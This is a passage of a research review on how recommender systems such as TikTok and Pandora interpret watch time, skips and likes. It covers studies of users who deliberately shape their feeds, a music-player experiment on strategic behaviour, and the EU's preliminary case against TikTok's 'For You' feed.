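The study also measured whether negative feedback improves recommendations. It tested how often the model ranked a song that a listener had given a thumbs-up above one from the same station that they had given a thumbs-down. Using negative feedback raised accuracy by about six percentage points, and nearly all of the gain came from using disliked and skipped songs as negative examples instead of random ones. Random songs make poor negative examples because they are too easy, and even the basic model was right more than 99% of the time when tested against them.

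Earlier, Pan and colleagues had found that adding skipped videos as negative examples made SASRec worse. One difference is that Pandora's model paired a liked song with a skipped one only when there was no thumbs-down from the same day and station. The Pandora results also contain a hint of the problem at Kuaishou. As the researchers used more real negative examples, disliked songs fell in the model's overall ranking, but so did liked songs, more slowly.

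Including skips in a listener's history added only about half a percentage point of accuracy. Skips mainly helped by letting the service personalise music for people who had never given a thumbs-up, which increased the number of users it could cover by 50%. Accuracy was about two percentage points lower for users whose feedback was almost all skips, a small loss given that the service would otherwise have almost no data on them.

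### When satisfied and disappointed people leave the same record

A long or short visit can be ambiguous even if the user is perfectly rational. Ma (2026) shows this in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* with a model of someone working through a list of search results. The search engine ranks the results by a noisy estimate of relevance. The user knows this, but doesn't know how good the results are overall.

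Inspecting a result costs the user c in time and effort and reveals how relevant it is. After inspecting τ results, they can stop and take the best option found so far, whose value is M. This may be an outside option that they had from the start, such as going to a shop. Their payoff is

U = M − τc

By inspecting an item, the user may find a better option and also learns something about the rest of the page. Under the best strategy, which Ma calls a standout rule, the user stops once their best option so far exceeds their current estimate of the page's quality by a margin that depends on how far down the list they are.

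Suppose someone is looking for a tent. They could buy one in town, which they value at 5, and each search result they inspect takes 1 off the value they end up with. If the first result is worth 9, they take it and end up with 8. If it is worth only 1, they may decide that the whole page is poor and go to the shop, ending up with 4. The standout rule covers both cases, because a terrible first result lowers their estimate of the page enough that the shop stands out. If the first result is mediocre, they keep looking.

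In both of the first two cases, the log records one inspected result. A third possibility is that the user trusted the search engine enough to stop after the first result, whatever it was. Ma calls the three reasons for stopping commit, cut-losses and trust, and applies the same reasoning to dwell time and session length. A short session may come from someone who quickly found what they wanted or from someone who quickly gave up.

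A later event can distinguish these people, but more records of the same kind won't. If the user buys the tent, the purchase shows that they found something and which result it was. Ma gives a completed booking and a long read as other examples. So a long read can still be useful evidence about one article, even though the length of the whole session is ambiguous.

Depth is also more informative than this might suggest, because someone who reaches the fifth result must have been willing to continue after seeing the first four. Ma trained a ranking model on this signal, using public logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu, and its rankings agreed with expert judgments of relevance more closely than those of comparable models trained on clicks. But as the top result becomes more reliable, more people stop there, and the search engine gets less data on whether a lower result deserved to be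 higher.

The model fits shopping and search better than entertainment. Someone looking for a tent wants one good result, whereas someone watching short videos gets something from each video, not from a result at the end. Many feeds also lack an event, such as a purchase, that would show whether the time was well spent.

### Watching things one doesn't want to watch

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop Ma's assumption that users always act in their own interest. They model a person as having two minds, an impulsive "system 1" that is drawn to the next item and a reflective "system 2" that cares whether the item is worth the time. Either can keep the person on the platform, and the log doesn't record which one was responsible.

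The platform in this model tries to maximise the user's reflective satisfaction, but it can only observe engagement, so it assumes that people want what they watch. Any harm comes from that assumption and would occur even if the platform didn't care about advertising revenue.

In a simplified example with made-up numbers, someone opens an app that has five videos worth watching. Each of the five gives them 2 units of value, net of the time spent watching, and each later video leaves them 1 unit worse off. On reflection they would stop after five, but after the fifth video and each one that follows, there is a probability p that impulse leads them to watch another. They watch p / (1 − p) extra videos on average.

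| Probability that impulse wins | Average number of videos watched | Average net value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 1 |
| 95% | 24 | −9 |

Between the first two rows, viewing more than doubles while the value to the person falls by almost 90%. In the third row, they would be better off never opening the app. Someone who can foresee this will quit, which in this example happens once p passes about 91%. If a platform gradually made its feed harder to put down, engagement would rise steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues' model produces this pattern, with users suddenly going "cold turkey", as well as long sessions that people get little from.

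More engagement can also be good in the model. If the app keeps p at 50% but finds eight worthwhile videos instead of five, the person watches nine on average and the net value rises from 9 to 15. Watch time goes up in both cases, so the platform can't tell from the increase alone whether it has found better videos or more compulsive ones.

This model is theoretical, so it can show that such things are possible but not how often they happen. It does identify a problem that the duration corrections can't fix. Even a perfect estimate of how long someone would have watched a video wouldn't reveal whether they were glad to have watched it. Ma's purchase data may not reveal this either, since people also buy things on impulse. Asking people afterwards what was worth their time can provide some of the missing information.

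### The European Commission's case against TikTok

European regulators made a similar argument about a real feed on 6 November 2026. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. The Commission objects to "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows a person more and more of a subject that interests them. It considers this potentially harmful when the subject is, for example, sadness, isolation or body image.

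The finding depends on how TikTok interprets watching. According to the press release, which Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes at length, the system treats repeatedly watching or liking potentially triggering videos, such as those about weight loss, as "positive signs of interest" and recommends more. The Commission also says that tapping "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

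Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that Commission officials said they had deliberately examined videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as the "what I eat in a day" trend. They argued that such videos can look harmless individually but do damage through repetition. The problem is therefore hard to solve by removing content, since no single video needs to be objectionable.

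TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" in a statement quoted by Chan (2026) in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, and said they misrepresent the platform's architecture and its commitment to safety. It also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. TikTok can now examine the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of TikTok's annual revenue.

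TikTok's own public description lists watching and finishing videos among its inputs, so the general mechanism is hard to dispute. The claims that its safeguards don't work are harder for outsiders to assess, because the investigators are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. Martin reports that the investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design.

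Repeated watching also doesn't show that a video was unwelcome, since some people who watch videos about sadness may find them comforting. This is a good reason to give more weight to what users explicitly ask for.

The Commission wants TikTok to do that, and also to stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations. The second change would probably remove skips as a signal too, since a skip is a very short viewing time. Someone who now swipes past weight-loss videos to get rid of them would have to rely on the explicit controls, which would need to work much better than the Commission says they do today.

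## Why would someone skip a video they like or watch one they do not?

Someone who enjoys cat videos may still swipe one away because they don't want a feed full of cats. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) distinguished naive from strategic users to capture this behaviour in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, which models a person and a platform playing a repeated game. For their music-player experiment, they reduced the model to the parts they could test.

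### The skipped cat video

At each step t, the platform recommends an item, Z_t, and the person responds with some behaviour, B_t, such as listening to a song for 50 seconds and clicking "like". The payoff U(Z_t, B_t) is how much the person gets out of responding to that item in that way. A naive user always chooses the response with the highest immediate payoff:

naive response = argmax over B of U(Z_t, B)

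"Argmax" means the choice that gives the largest payoff. The formula contains nothing about the algorithm, so a naive user satisfies the exogeneity assumption.

A strategic user chooses a policy, π, which is a rule for responding to whatever the platform recommends. They pick the policy with the highest expected total payoff over all T items:

strategic policy = argmax over π of E[U(Z_1, B_1) + U(Z_2, B_2) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)]

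E is an average over the sequences of recommendations and responses that the person thinks could follow. These sequences depend on A, the algorithm that the person believes the platform uses to choose the next recommendation from past behaviour. This belief can be completely wrong. If T is 1, there are no later items to influence, so the two policies are the same.

Suppose watching a cat video is worth 1 to someone and skipping it is worth 0. They believe that the app will fill the next n places in their feed with cat videos worth 0.3 each if they watch it, and will keep showing them a mix worth 0.5 per video if they skip it.

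| Later videos affected (n) | Total if they watch (1 + 0.3n) | Total if they skip (0.5n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 16.0 | 25.0 |

A naive user watches the video, while a strategic user skips it if n is more than 5, which is a low threshold. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, analysed viewing histories donated by 100 TikTok users, who saw an average of 332 videos a day. At that rate, 2% of a day's feed is more than six videos, so a strategic user would skip a cat video if they expected it to affect even that much of the feed.

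When someone skips a video they would have enjoyed twice as much as a typical one, the app records a dislike. That record is wrong, but it may still lead to the feed they want.

A strategic user's behavior also depends on which signals they think the app uses. Cen and colleagues point out that someone who thinks Instagram tracks dwell time might stop watching a cat video early, while someone who thinks it tracks only likes might watch to the end without tapping "like".

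The example also exposes a gap in the model. The first cat video is worth 1 and later ones only 0.3, probably because people get tired of cats rather than because the later videos are worse. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their payoff function scores each item separately and so leaves out a preference for variety, which is one of the main reasons people give for skipping things on purpose.

### What a false signal costs

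Users can easily game dwell time and skips because they control both, and the platform can rarely check whether either reflects their actual interest. TikTok, for example, has no independent record of whether someone who skipped a video was bored.

Likes have the same problem and are even easier to fake. Someone who has listened to 50 seconds of a song may get the same benefit whether they then click "like" or "dislike", so they can choose whichever they think will improve their recommendations. In their 2023 paper, Cen and colleagues describe how a platform might respond. Facebook might notice that people use the like button selectively and start tracking how quickly they scroll, hoping for a more reliable signal. Once users find out, they can change how they scroll, and the platform has to look for another signal.

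Is dwell time at least more credible than a like? Economists who study signalling would ask whether the signal costs more to fake than to send sincerely. For a 40-second clip, the costs look roughly like this:

| Action | Cost to someone who enjoys the clip | Cost to someone who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Tap "like" | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Watch to the end | Nothing | 40 seconds of boredom |
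| Let it play and look away | Missing the clip | Almost nothing |
| Skip after one second | Missing most of the clip | Nothing |

A full watch is harder to fake than a like, so it is better evidence of interest, provided that the person is actually watching. Sitting through one boring video is only mildly unpleasant, but few people will do it hundreds of times a day. A skip is easier to fake than a full watch. The person misses a video they would have enjoyed, but another starts at once and may be just as good.

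Interviews fit this pattern. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) spoke to 34 Mandarin-speaking users of apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote. Twenty said they deliberately swiped past or ignored posts to influence their recommendations, but only four said they deliberately lingered. The extra time that lingering takes may not be the only reason for the difference, since people probably think about managing their feed mostly when something in it annoys them.

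Users can build up dwell time with little effort by leaving videos or music playing unattended. In a survey that Cen and colleagues ran after their experiment, one participant described leaving the room while YouTube plays things they like or dislike, to keep its recommendations varied. Another leaves a playlist from one genre running for a day or two to get more music like it. Platforms can filter out the most obvious cases. In part of their analysis, Masood and colleagues discarded any view that lasted more than three times the length of the video, in case the user had walked away. That rule would still have kept a view of a 40-second clip that looped twice while the user was away.

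The time it takes to linger on a video matters less if the user has no reason to deceive the platform. A person who taps a button to ask for more snowboarding videos is believable even though tapping takes almost no effort, because a false answer would only spoil their own feed. Making them sit through dull snowboarding clips to send the same message would waste their time. Signals that take time or effort to send are more useful against people who want to mislead the system, but those people also have the most reason to automate their watching.

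Lingering on a video can also lead to unwanted recommendations later. A TikTok audit, *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), noted that people can easily undo a like or unfollow someone, but can't "unwatch" a video. One person Li and colleagues interviewed finished a long video, then had to mark related posts as "Not interested" several times to reduce its effect.

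### Teaching the system

For *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023), Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata asked TikTok users whether they did anything to curate their feeds. One respondent sorts videos into right and wrong categories, watches the right ones to the end "even if I am not interested in that particular video", and skips the wrong ones. Another turns to animal videos and comedy when the feed gets too dark, and sometimes presses like on videos they don't enjoy to see more of that type.

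Music listeners also give feedback that misrepresents their opinion of a song but reflects their taste in artists or genres. A participant in Cen and colleagues' study hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up because they loved the band and punk music in general. Others don't skip mediocre songs by artists they love, so that the service will keep playing those artists.

A person may also try to tell the system something it doesn't already know. One man in Li and colleagues' study liked both badminton and snowboarding. Snowboarding was a new interest, so he spent more time on snowboarding videos when he was adjusting his feed. His watch time would make snowboarding look like his favourite, even if he enjoyed both equally.

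Of the 34 people interviewed, 21 used the "Not interested" button, but some found swiping quicker, and others thought the button was too drastic. One woman worried that if many people pressed it, the post might not reach those who needed it. Another person swiped past things that didn't interest them but that they considered part of the real world. People used stronger measures, such as blocking or reporting, when something offended them. A deliberate skip can therefore be a mild request, and a system that treats it as firm rejection will overcorrect.

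### Avoiding being typecast

Someone may skip a video they like because they want a more varied feed. Of the 34 people Li and colleagues interviewed, 18 had tried to make their feeds more varied, mostly indirectly. The researchers coded 29 links between this goal and a kind of feedback, of which 24 involved behaviour such as searching for a new topic or ignoring familiar posts, and five involved explicit feedback. For unpleasant content, people mostly used explicit feedback (10 of 12 cases).

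The paper opens with a design student who swipes quickly past Douyin videos she would normally enjoy, hoping to be shown something different. Others stop using an app for a while. One man watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, was shown a lot of AI content, and stayed away until it subsided. He meant his absence as a signal, but a platform could easily misinterpret it as an ordinary break, such as a holiday.

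The YouTube user who leaves the room also clicks "like" on videos they dislike and "dislike" on videos they like, and subscribes to dozens of channels. They use the recommendations for surprises and their subscriptions to find the videos they really want.

### Hiding interests and protecting accounts

People also hide interests, and not only out of embarrassment. A respondent to the TikTok survey was deeply interested in religion but preferred to engage with it "somewhere less frivolous than tik tok". Someone who worked in retail avoided looking up videos about it because they didn't want to think about work in their free time. Judging by the logs, both people would seem uninterested in these topics, and for TikTok's purposes that may be the right conclusion.

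A user's recommendations can also come to reflect someone else's interests. One participant in Cen and colleagues' study gets nervous when a friend with different musical tastes wants to search for something on the participant's phone. Another keeps multiple YouTube accounts so that links from friends don't affect the main one. Several participants use private browsing to look something up without changing their recommendations or the adverts they see.

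In the cat example, private browsing is better than both other options. The person skips the video in their feed and watches it privately, which takes some extra effort but gives them 1 + 0.5n. The main account still records a dislike, and the platform can't link the private view to that account unless it can identify the person another way.

Haupt and colleagues asked 100 people what they would do if TikTok offered a private mode that recorded nothing. Ten said they would watch things they currently avoid being associated with, nine would watch things they didn't want clogging their feed, and nine would explore new topics. The last two groups, 18 people, were holding back at least partly because of what TikTok might recommend next. Another 14 said they wouldn't change anything because they would get less personalised recommendations. They also understood that TikTok was learning from them,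 but were happy with that.

Some people choose what to watch or skip with other users' feeds in mind. For *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata surveyed 100 Americans who used social media, streaming or music platforms. Thirty-two had interacted with something, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. Most of those who interacted wanted to promote creators or causes they supported. Among the 20 who held back, eight described trying to limit the spread of content they considered harmful, such as a sensational news story.

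### How common is this?

Nearly 60% of the people in Haupt and colleagues' survey said they took action to curate their TikTok feeds. The researchers collected 118 responses from people in the United States in December 2022 and January 2023, and analysed the 100 complete ones. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and these workers may think more than most people about how websites track them. About half the respondents were aged 40 to 69 and more than 40% were in their thirties, so the survey included very few of the young adults who make up much of TikTok's audience.

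The 60% figure covers several kinds of behaviour. In the survey, 21% made sure to watch or engage with things they wanted to see more of, and 17% used explicit feedback such as likes and follows. Some of the first group may only be describing ordinary viewing, because people who watch what they like will also get more of it. The figure is therefore too broad to estimate how many people watch videos they don't enjoy or skip ones they do.

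Fedorova and colleagues got similar results in May 2025 from 100 respondents on a different website, Prolific. Of these, 68 had intentionally interacted with something to influence their recommendations, 62 had intentionally avoided interacting, and 92 believed their behaviour affected what they were shown. The questions also covered likes, comments and subscriptions, and someone who had done it only once would have answered yes.

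In Cen and colleagues' survey, about 47% of participants clearly described strategic behaviour on real platforms, 28% did not, and the rest were unclear. This is the least reliable of the three figures. ChatGPT classified the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it counted as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, and participants answered it just after an experiment about how algorithms learn.

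The surveys are strong evidence that strategic users are not rare, but they don't show what share of a platform's skips are deliberate. That share could be small even if most people occasionally skip videos on purpose to influence their recommendations. Someone who sees 332 videos a day and deliberately skips three of them would count as strategic in any of these surveys, but about 99% of their record would be unaffected.

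### When the theory behind the behaviour is wrong

All these tactics rely on a folk theory, which is a user's own explanation, right or wrong, of how an algorithm works. People build these theories from experience, guesses and other people's advice. Some are fairly accurate, such as the idea that TikTok tracks which videos people finish. A more doubtful theory led one of Li and colleagues' interviewees to talk loudly about certain topics near the phone so that the app would overhear.

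Haupt and colleagues tested which connections people expect an algorithm to make. They asked respondents which video they would watch if they wanted more sport in their feed but had only unrelated options. In one scenario, most chose a video about cutting beards. Across the scenarios, more than half of respondents explained their choices by saying that some topics appeal more to men or to women. If people chose videos this way on a real platform, the platform could conclude that a football fan was interested in beards. However, the choices were hypothetical, and a real user could search for football instead.

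Masood and colleagues used the donated TikTok histories to test a common folk theory that liking or sharing a video immediately brings more similar ones. They used an AI model to convert each video's content into a list of numbers, then measured how far apart videos were. Two gaming videos were 28 units apart, while a gaming video and a concert video were about 57 apart.

If the theory were right, the videos shown after a like would have been closer to the liked video than those shown before it. Across about 83,000 likes, the next ten videos were on average 4.6 units further away than the previous ten. The result for shares was similar. This is good evidence against a large immediate effect, but it doesn't show that likes do nothing. People may be most likely to like a video after seeing several similar ones, and such a run would usually end soon whether or not they liked it. The analysis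 also didn't test the effect of watching a video to the end, or whether a like has an effect days later.

Acting on a wrong theory can leave someone worse off than behaving naively. Suppose the person in the cat example skips the video because they think watching it would affect the next ten, giving them a total of 4 instead of 5. If watching wouldn't actually have changed the mix, they would have got 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 by watching. If the app also responds to the skip by removing cat videos, lowering the value of the mix to 0.4, they get only 10 × 0.4 = 4.

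One respondent in the TikTok survey always skipped an annoying creator and suspected that TikTok had interpreted this as dislike of the whole topic. Another wanted clean stand-up comedy but often couldn't tell which clips were clean while scrolling. They ended up watching a lot of other stand-up, which they thought did a "poor job of training the TikTok algorithm". Understanding how the algorithm works doesn't help much if a person has to watch a video to find out whether they should have skipped it.

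Wrong theories can last because feeds change constantly and users rarely see what would have happened if they had acted differently. One woman told Li and colleagues that she thought the platform reduced unwanted content slightly, waited to see whether she noticed, and then reduced it further. She may be right, but she could take any improvement in her feed as confirmation and still see a lack of improvement as a reason to keep giving feedback.

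## Do people change how they watch and skip when they know it counts?

Many people say in surveys that they manage their recommendations, but surveys don't show whether they behave differently as a result. Testing that requires changing what people believe about an algorithm and recording what they do, which Cen and colleagues did with a music player. How often people pressed "like" and "dislike" changed a lot, and people who expected recommendations listened faster. The evidence that people used listening time as a signal is much weaker.

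A naive user would react to a song the same way whatever they believed about the algorithm. Researchers can test for this by leading randomly assigned groups to believe different things about what the algorithm tracks and whether recommendations will follow. If the groups then behave differently, at least some participants aren't naive. Researchers don't need to know anyone's real taste in music to run this test.

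### The music player

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people for *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms* through Connect, an online service that finds research participants. They excluded 28 people with technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was more than four standard deviations from the average. That left 657 people, nearly 90% of the sample. The last exclusion isn't ideal, because it depends on the behaviour that the experiment measures.

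Each participant had two five-minute sessions. In both, the player chose songs at random from 196 popular songs in 16 genres. Participants could like, dislike, skip, pause or restart a song, or jump to another point in it.

Before the first session, the researchers told a random half of the participants they were testing a music-discovery algorithm, which would learn each person's preferences and recommend songs at the end. They told the other half they wanted to learn what music people in general like. The first session was a warm-up, and the researchers asked everyone to use the player as they would Spotify or Pandora.

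Before the second session, the researchers randomly divided people again, this time into three groups. They told a "likes group" that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes than in the warm-up, and a "dwell-time group" that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. An uninformed group got the same instructions as before. Combining the two promises with the three descriptions gave six conditions, with about 110 people in each.

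### Why the songs had to be random

Suppose the player had personalised its songs. Someone in the likes group presses "like" on two punk songs, hears more punk, and likes that too. Someone in the dwell-time group has the same taste but presses nothing, so they keep hearing a mixture and find less to like. By the end, the first person has used the button far more often, partly because of the instructions and partly because they heard more songs they liked, and the researchers couldn't have separated the two causes.

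When the songs are chosen at random, each group hears the same music on average, so any systematic difference between the groups must come from the instructions. A platform can't easily answer the question from its own logs, because a change in behaviour there quickly changes what people see.

The drawback is that people's actions had no effect until the sessions were over, so they couldn't learn which tactics worked and adjust. The experiment therefore measures how people act on a belief that someone has just given them, whereas users of real platforms mostly have to work out their own beliefs.

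### Telling people what counts

The researchers chose five main measures in advance. The first two result columns in the table compare each group with the uninformed group, and the last column compares people who expected recommendations with people who didn't.

| Measure in the second session | Likes group | Dwell-time group | Expected recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs liked or disliked | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
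| Skips within five seconds | No significant change | No significant change | +3.0 |
| Other clicks, such as pausing | No significant change | No significant change | +6.9 |
| Average time per song | No significant change | No significant change | About a fifth shorter |
| Spread of times across songs | Narrower, p = .06 | Wider, p = .06 | About a quarter narrower |

The instructions had a strong effect on likes and dislikes. People in the likes group rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the dwell-time group. Only 4% of the likes group rated one song or none, compared with 15% of the uninformed group and 23% of the dwell-time group. These differences also hold for the number of ratings per song heard.

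The drop in the dwell-time group occurred even though its instructions didn't mention likes. People seem to have assumed that the buttons normally matter, and used them less when told that the algorithm gave more weight to dwell time.

The results for dwell time are much weaker. Telling people that dwell time counts did not significantly change how long they listened on average, or how often they skipped within five seconds. The estimated effects on early skips are slightly negative, although people using listening time to reject songs would presumably skip more of them early. For average listening time, the published estimate and its standard error imply a 95% range from about 4% shorter to 22% longer, which rules out a very large change but not a moderate one.

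The average could also miss strategic behaviour. Suppose someone who would normally listen to two songs for 30 seconds each instead listens to one for 50 seconds and the other for 10, to show which they prefer. The average is still 30 seconds, but the times are much further apart. Cen and colleagues therefore also measured the spread of listening times. It was about 17% wider in the dwell-time group than in the uninformed group, as they had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing several measures.

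The spread of listening times may still contain more evidence than that result suggests. Of the two informed groups, the dwell-time group had a wider spread and the likes group a narrower one, leaving a gap of about 40% between them. Cen and colleagues don't report a test of this gap, but judging by their standard errors, it would probably be significant. However, this comparison was chosen after seeing the results, and about half of the gap comes from the narrower spread in the likes group. Perhaps people normally use listening time as a signal to some extent and stop when they think likes are enough. A new experiment would have to confirm this.

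### Expecting recommendations

People who expected recommendations went through the songs faster. Of these people, 20% listened for less than ten seconds per song on average, compared with 11% of those who expected none. Those who expected recommendations also made 3.0 more early skips and rated 3.6 more songs.

These results partly measure the same change, because people who spend less time on each song hear more songs and so have more chances to rate and skip. In a five-minute session, someone who spends 25 seconds on each song hears 12 songs, while someone who spends 20 seconds hears 15. If both rate half of what they hear, the second person gives 7.5 ratings instead of 6, even though they are no more likely to rate any given song.

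Cen and colleagues report the results per song in an appendix and say that these don't change their interpretation. That is fair for the likes and dwell-time groups, but the effects of expecting recommendations look weaker. The increase in ratings per song heard is not significant, and the increase in early skips per song heard is only marginal (p < .1). The finding of shorter listening time is more reliable because it is already an average per song.

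People changed their dwell time when they thought it would affect what they heard later. The spread of their listening times narrowed, as one would expect if they were moving quickly through everything, and they didn't linger on their favourites. Cen and colleagues suggest that listeners were trying to give the algorithm more feedback by getting through more songs. This fits the interviews with users of Chinese apps, in which far more people described deliberate swiping than deliberate lingering.

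A less strategic explanation is that the researchers told these participants the study was about discovering music, and people in the mood to discover music may sample songs quickly whatever they think the algorithm will do. Impatience is a less likely cause, because every session lasted five minutes, so skipping wouldn't have brought the recommendations sooner.

People heard about the recommendations before the warm-up, so the experiment also has no record of how they used the player without that knowledge. The difference in listening time almost disappears when the analysis adjusts for warm-up behaviour, so most of it was already there during the warm-up. An immediate effect would produce this pattern, but so would a chance difference between the groups, and only the significance test guards against that possibility.

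### Who made the extra skips?

The extra early skips came mostly from people under 35. Expecting recommendations added 5.6 early skips in that group and 1.3 among older participants, a significant difference (p = .03). Older participants seem to have relied more on ratings and other clicks. They gave 4.4 extra ratings, compared with 2.7 for the younger group, and made 12.6 extra clicks of other kinds, compared with 2.7, but neither difference was significant at the usual level.

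Younger people may skip more because they are used to swiping on apps such as TikTok, but the evidence for an age difference is fairly weak. Cen and colleagues planned to look at people under 25 and at TikTok users, but they had only 72 participants under 25 and left the TikTok question out of the survey by mistake. They split participants at age 35 instead, and only early skips showed a clearly significant age difference among the several measures they examined.

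Expecting recommendations also had a larger effect on frequent users of music services. It added 4.7 ratings among people who used such services more than once a week, and 1.5 among the rest (p = .03). The difference in early skips was similar in size (4.2 against 0.9) but less certain. Frequent users have more to gain from good recommendations, but they may just be more comfortable with the controls.

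Expecting recommendations added three skips on average, but it seems to have made habitual skippers skip more without turning many other people into skippers. More than half of the participants made at most one early skip, whether or not they expected recommendations. However, 12% of those who expected recommendations made more than 20, compared with 6% of those who didn't.

### Were participants just being helpful?

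People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. If a researcher says that likes matter, a cooperative participant may press "like" more often without caring about the recommendations. Cen and colleagues give three reasons why this can't fully explain their results.

Cen and colleagues point out that people changed behaviour that the instructions didn't mention. For example, the dwell-time group gave fewer likes. But a cooperative participant could also have inferred that likes mattered less, because telling people that dwell time will get more attention suggests that other behaviour will get less. Cen and colleagues also cite the change in the likes group's listening times, which is one of the results that were not significant after correction.

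Their argument about the recommendations is better. Each person saw only one description of the study's purpose, and it didn't say which behaviour was wanted, so participants would have struggled to guess that the researchers hoped for more early skips. Still, the two descriptions differ in more than whether recommendations follow. Someone told they are helping to test an algorithm may feel they should give it plenty of data.

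They also argue that a demand effect wouldn't make younger people skip more and older people rate more, but it could if both groups were equally eager to help and each group used the controls it knew best.

In the experiment, the likes group gave more ratings and the dwell-time group gave fewer, by about the same proportion whether or not they expected recommendations. If people followed information about the algorithm to get better recommendations, those who expected recommendations should have followed it more closely. Cen and colleagues call the result surprising. They had already suggested that people might bring a habit of planning ahead from real platforms, which could explain it, but so could a wish to be helpful. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference.

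The exogeneity assumption fails in this experiment under any of these explanations, because people who heard the same songs on average reacted differently depending on what they believed about the algorithm. Which explanation is right affects whether the result would apply outside the experiment, since people on Spotify would still act out of self-interest and habit but would have no researcher to please.

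### The 47% figure

The usual evidence that people also behave this way outside the laboratory comes from a survey at the end of the study, in which 47% of participants described acting strategically on real platforms. ChatGPT classified their answers, and its classifications varied so much that a typical session could have produced any figure from 28% to 66%.

In an earlier draft, Cen and colleagues classified the answers by hand and counted about 20% of participants as definitely strategic, 42% as not strategic and 38% as unclear. Many of the unclear answers came from people who clearly knew about the algorithm but might have been pressing "like" simply because they liked something. For the later version, the researchers also instructed the classifier to put doubtful cases in the unclear category, yet it labelled more than twice as many participants as strategic.

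A safer estimate is that between a fifth and a half of participants described strategic behaviour. Even that range is weak evidence about watching and skipping, because the question's examples were giving a song a thumbs-up and avoiding an advertisement. A few participants brought up dwell time themselves. One said they quickly click away from things that don't interest them, in case the algorithm counts lingering as interest.

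People may also be poor judges of their own behaviour. Just over half said they had probably or definitely changed how they used the player between sessions. But among those who didn't say so, the likes group still gave about 2 more ratings than the uninformed group, and the dwell-time group gave about 3 fewer. Some of this behaviour may be too habitual for people to notice, in which case surveys would miss it.

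The earlier draft also reports that 60% of the people who expected recommendations said they changed their behaviour, compared with 41% of the others, and describes the 60% as strategic. In the later version, people who expected recommendations were slightly less likely to report a change, and the difference was not significant.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the study and no field experiment testing the same question on a real platform. The study does not seem to have appeared in a journal yet. Li's CV (2026) lists it as a working paper for which *Management Science* has requested minor revisions. A co-author presented the same experiment in an October 2025 talk, again with "nearly half" of participants reporting strategic behaviour.

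More recent work has mostly asked people what they do. The 2025 survey by Fedorova and colleagues, for example, didn't record their behaviour.

AI models of individual people may be poor substitutes for human participants in this experiment. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each of these "digital twins" its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the two in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers correlated with the humans' at only 0.20 on average. The twins also tended to be too rational, which would be a particular problem here because a twin might plan its skips carefully when the real person would just listen to the song.

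*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, 2026) reports a large trial of a "sleep reminder" campaign on a short-video platform. The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use but increased it by 14.75%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the trial. Luo argues that the campaign revealed strong demand for the content it promoted, and that the recommender system learned from the resulting behaviour. This shows that a message to users can change what an algorithm learns, though the users may not have been trying to influence it.

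To test this directly, researchers could tell a random group of users that watch time now counts for more, then compare them with users who weren't told. If the two groups behaved differently, their feeds would soon differ too, so the researchers would need to add randomly chosen videos to both groups' feeds and compare how long people watched those.

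## Can watching and skipping on purpose steer a live feed?

In the music-player experiment, the songs were random, so participants could not influence which one came next. A deliberate signal is only useful if the feed responds to it. Kaplan and colleagues tested whether TikTok's feed does, using test accounts run by software. These accounts have no tastes, so all their watching and skipping is in effect deliberate, and any lasting difference between the feeds of two matched accounts comes from those signals.

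Watching cooking videos raised their share of an account's feed to 44.5%, compared with 8.5% for a baseline account that skipped everything. Skipping the topic afterward reduced its share, but often only temporarily.

Kaplan and colleagues are all at Northeastern University in Boston. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* mistakenly credits Northwestern University.

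### Copies of the same account

Most earlier audits used TikTok's website, although about two-thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices. Kaplan and colleagues used the phone app and found a way to copy one account's viewing history to others. They could then skip cooking videos on one copy and tap "Not Interested" on another, and any difference between the feeds would not come from the accounts' earlier viewing. To check that the copying worked, they compared four copies with the original account. All five received similar numbers of cooking videos, and far more than accounts with no history.

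Each run had three phases of 200 videos:

1. An account searched for a topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through its main feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest.
2. Four copies of this account signalled that they had lost interest. Two skipped everything, and two tapped "Not Interested" on each video about the topic.
3. One account from each pair carried on as before, while the other went back to watching the topic.

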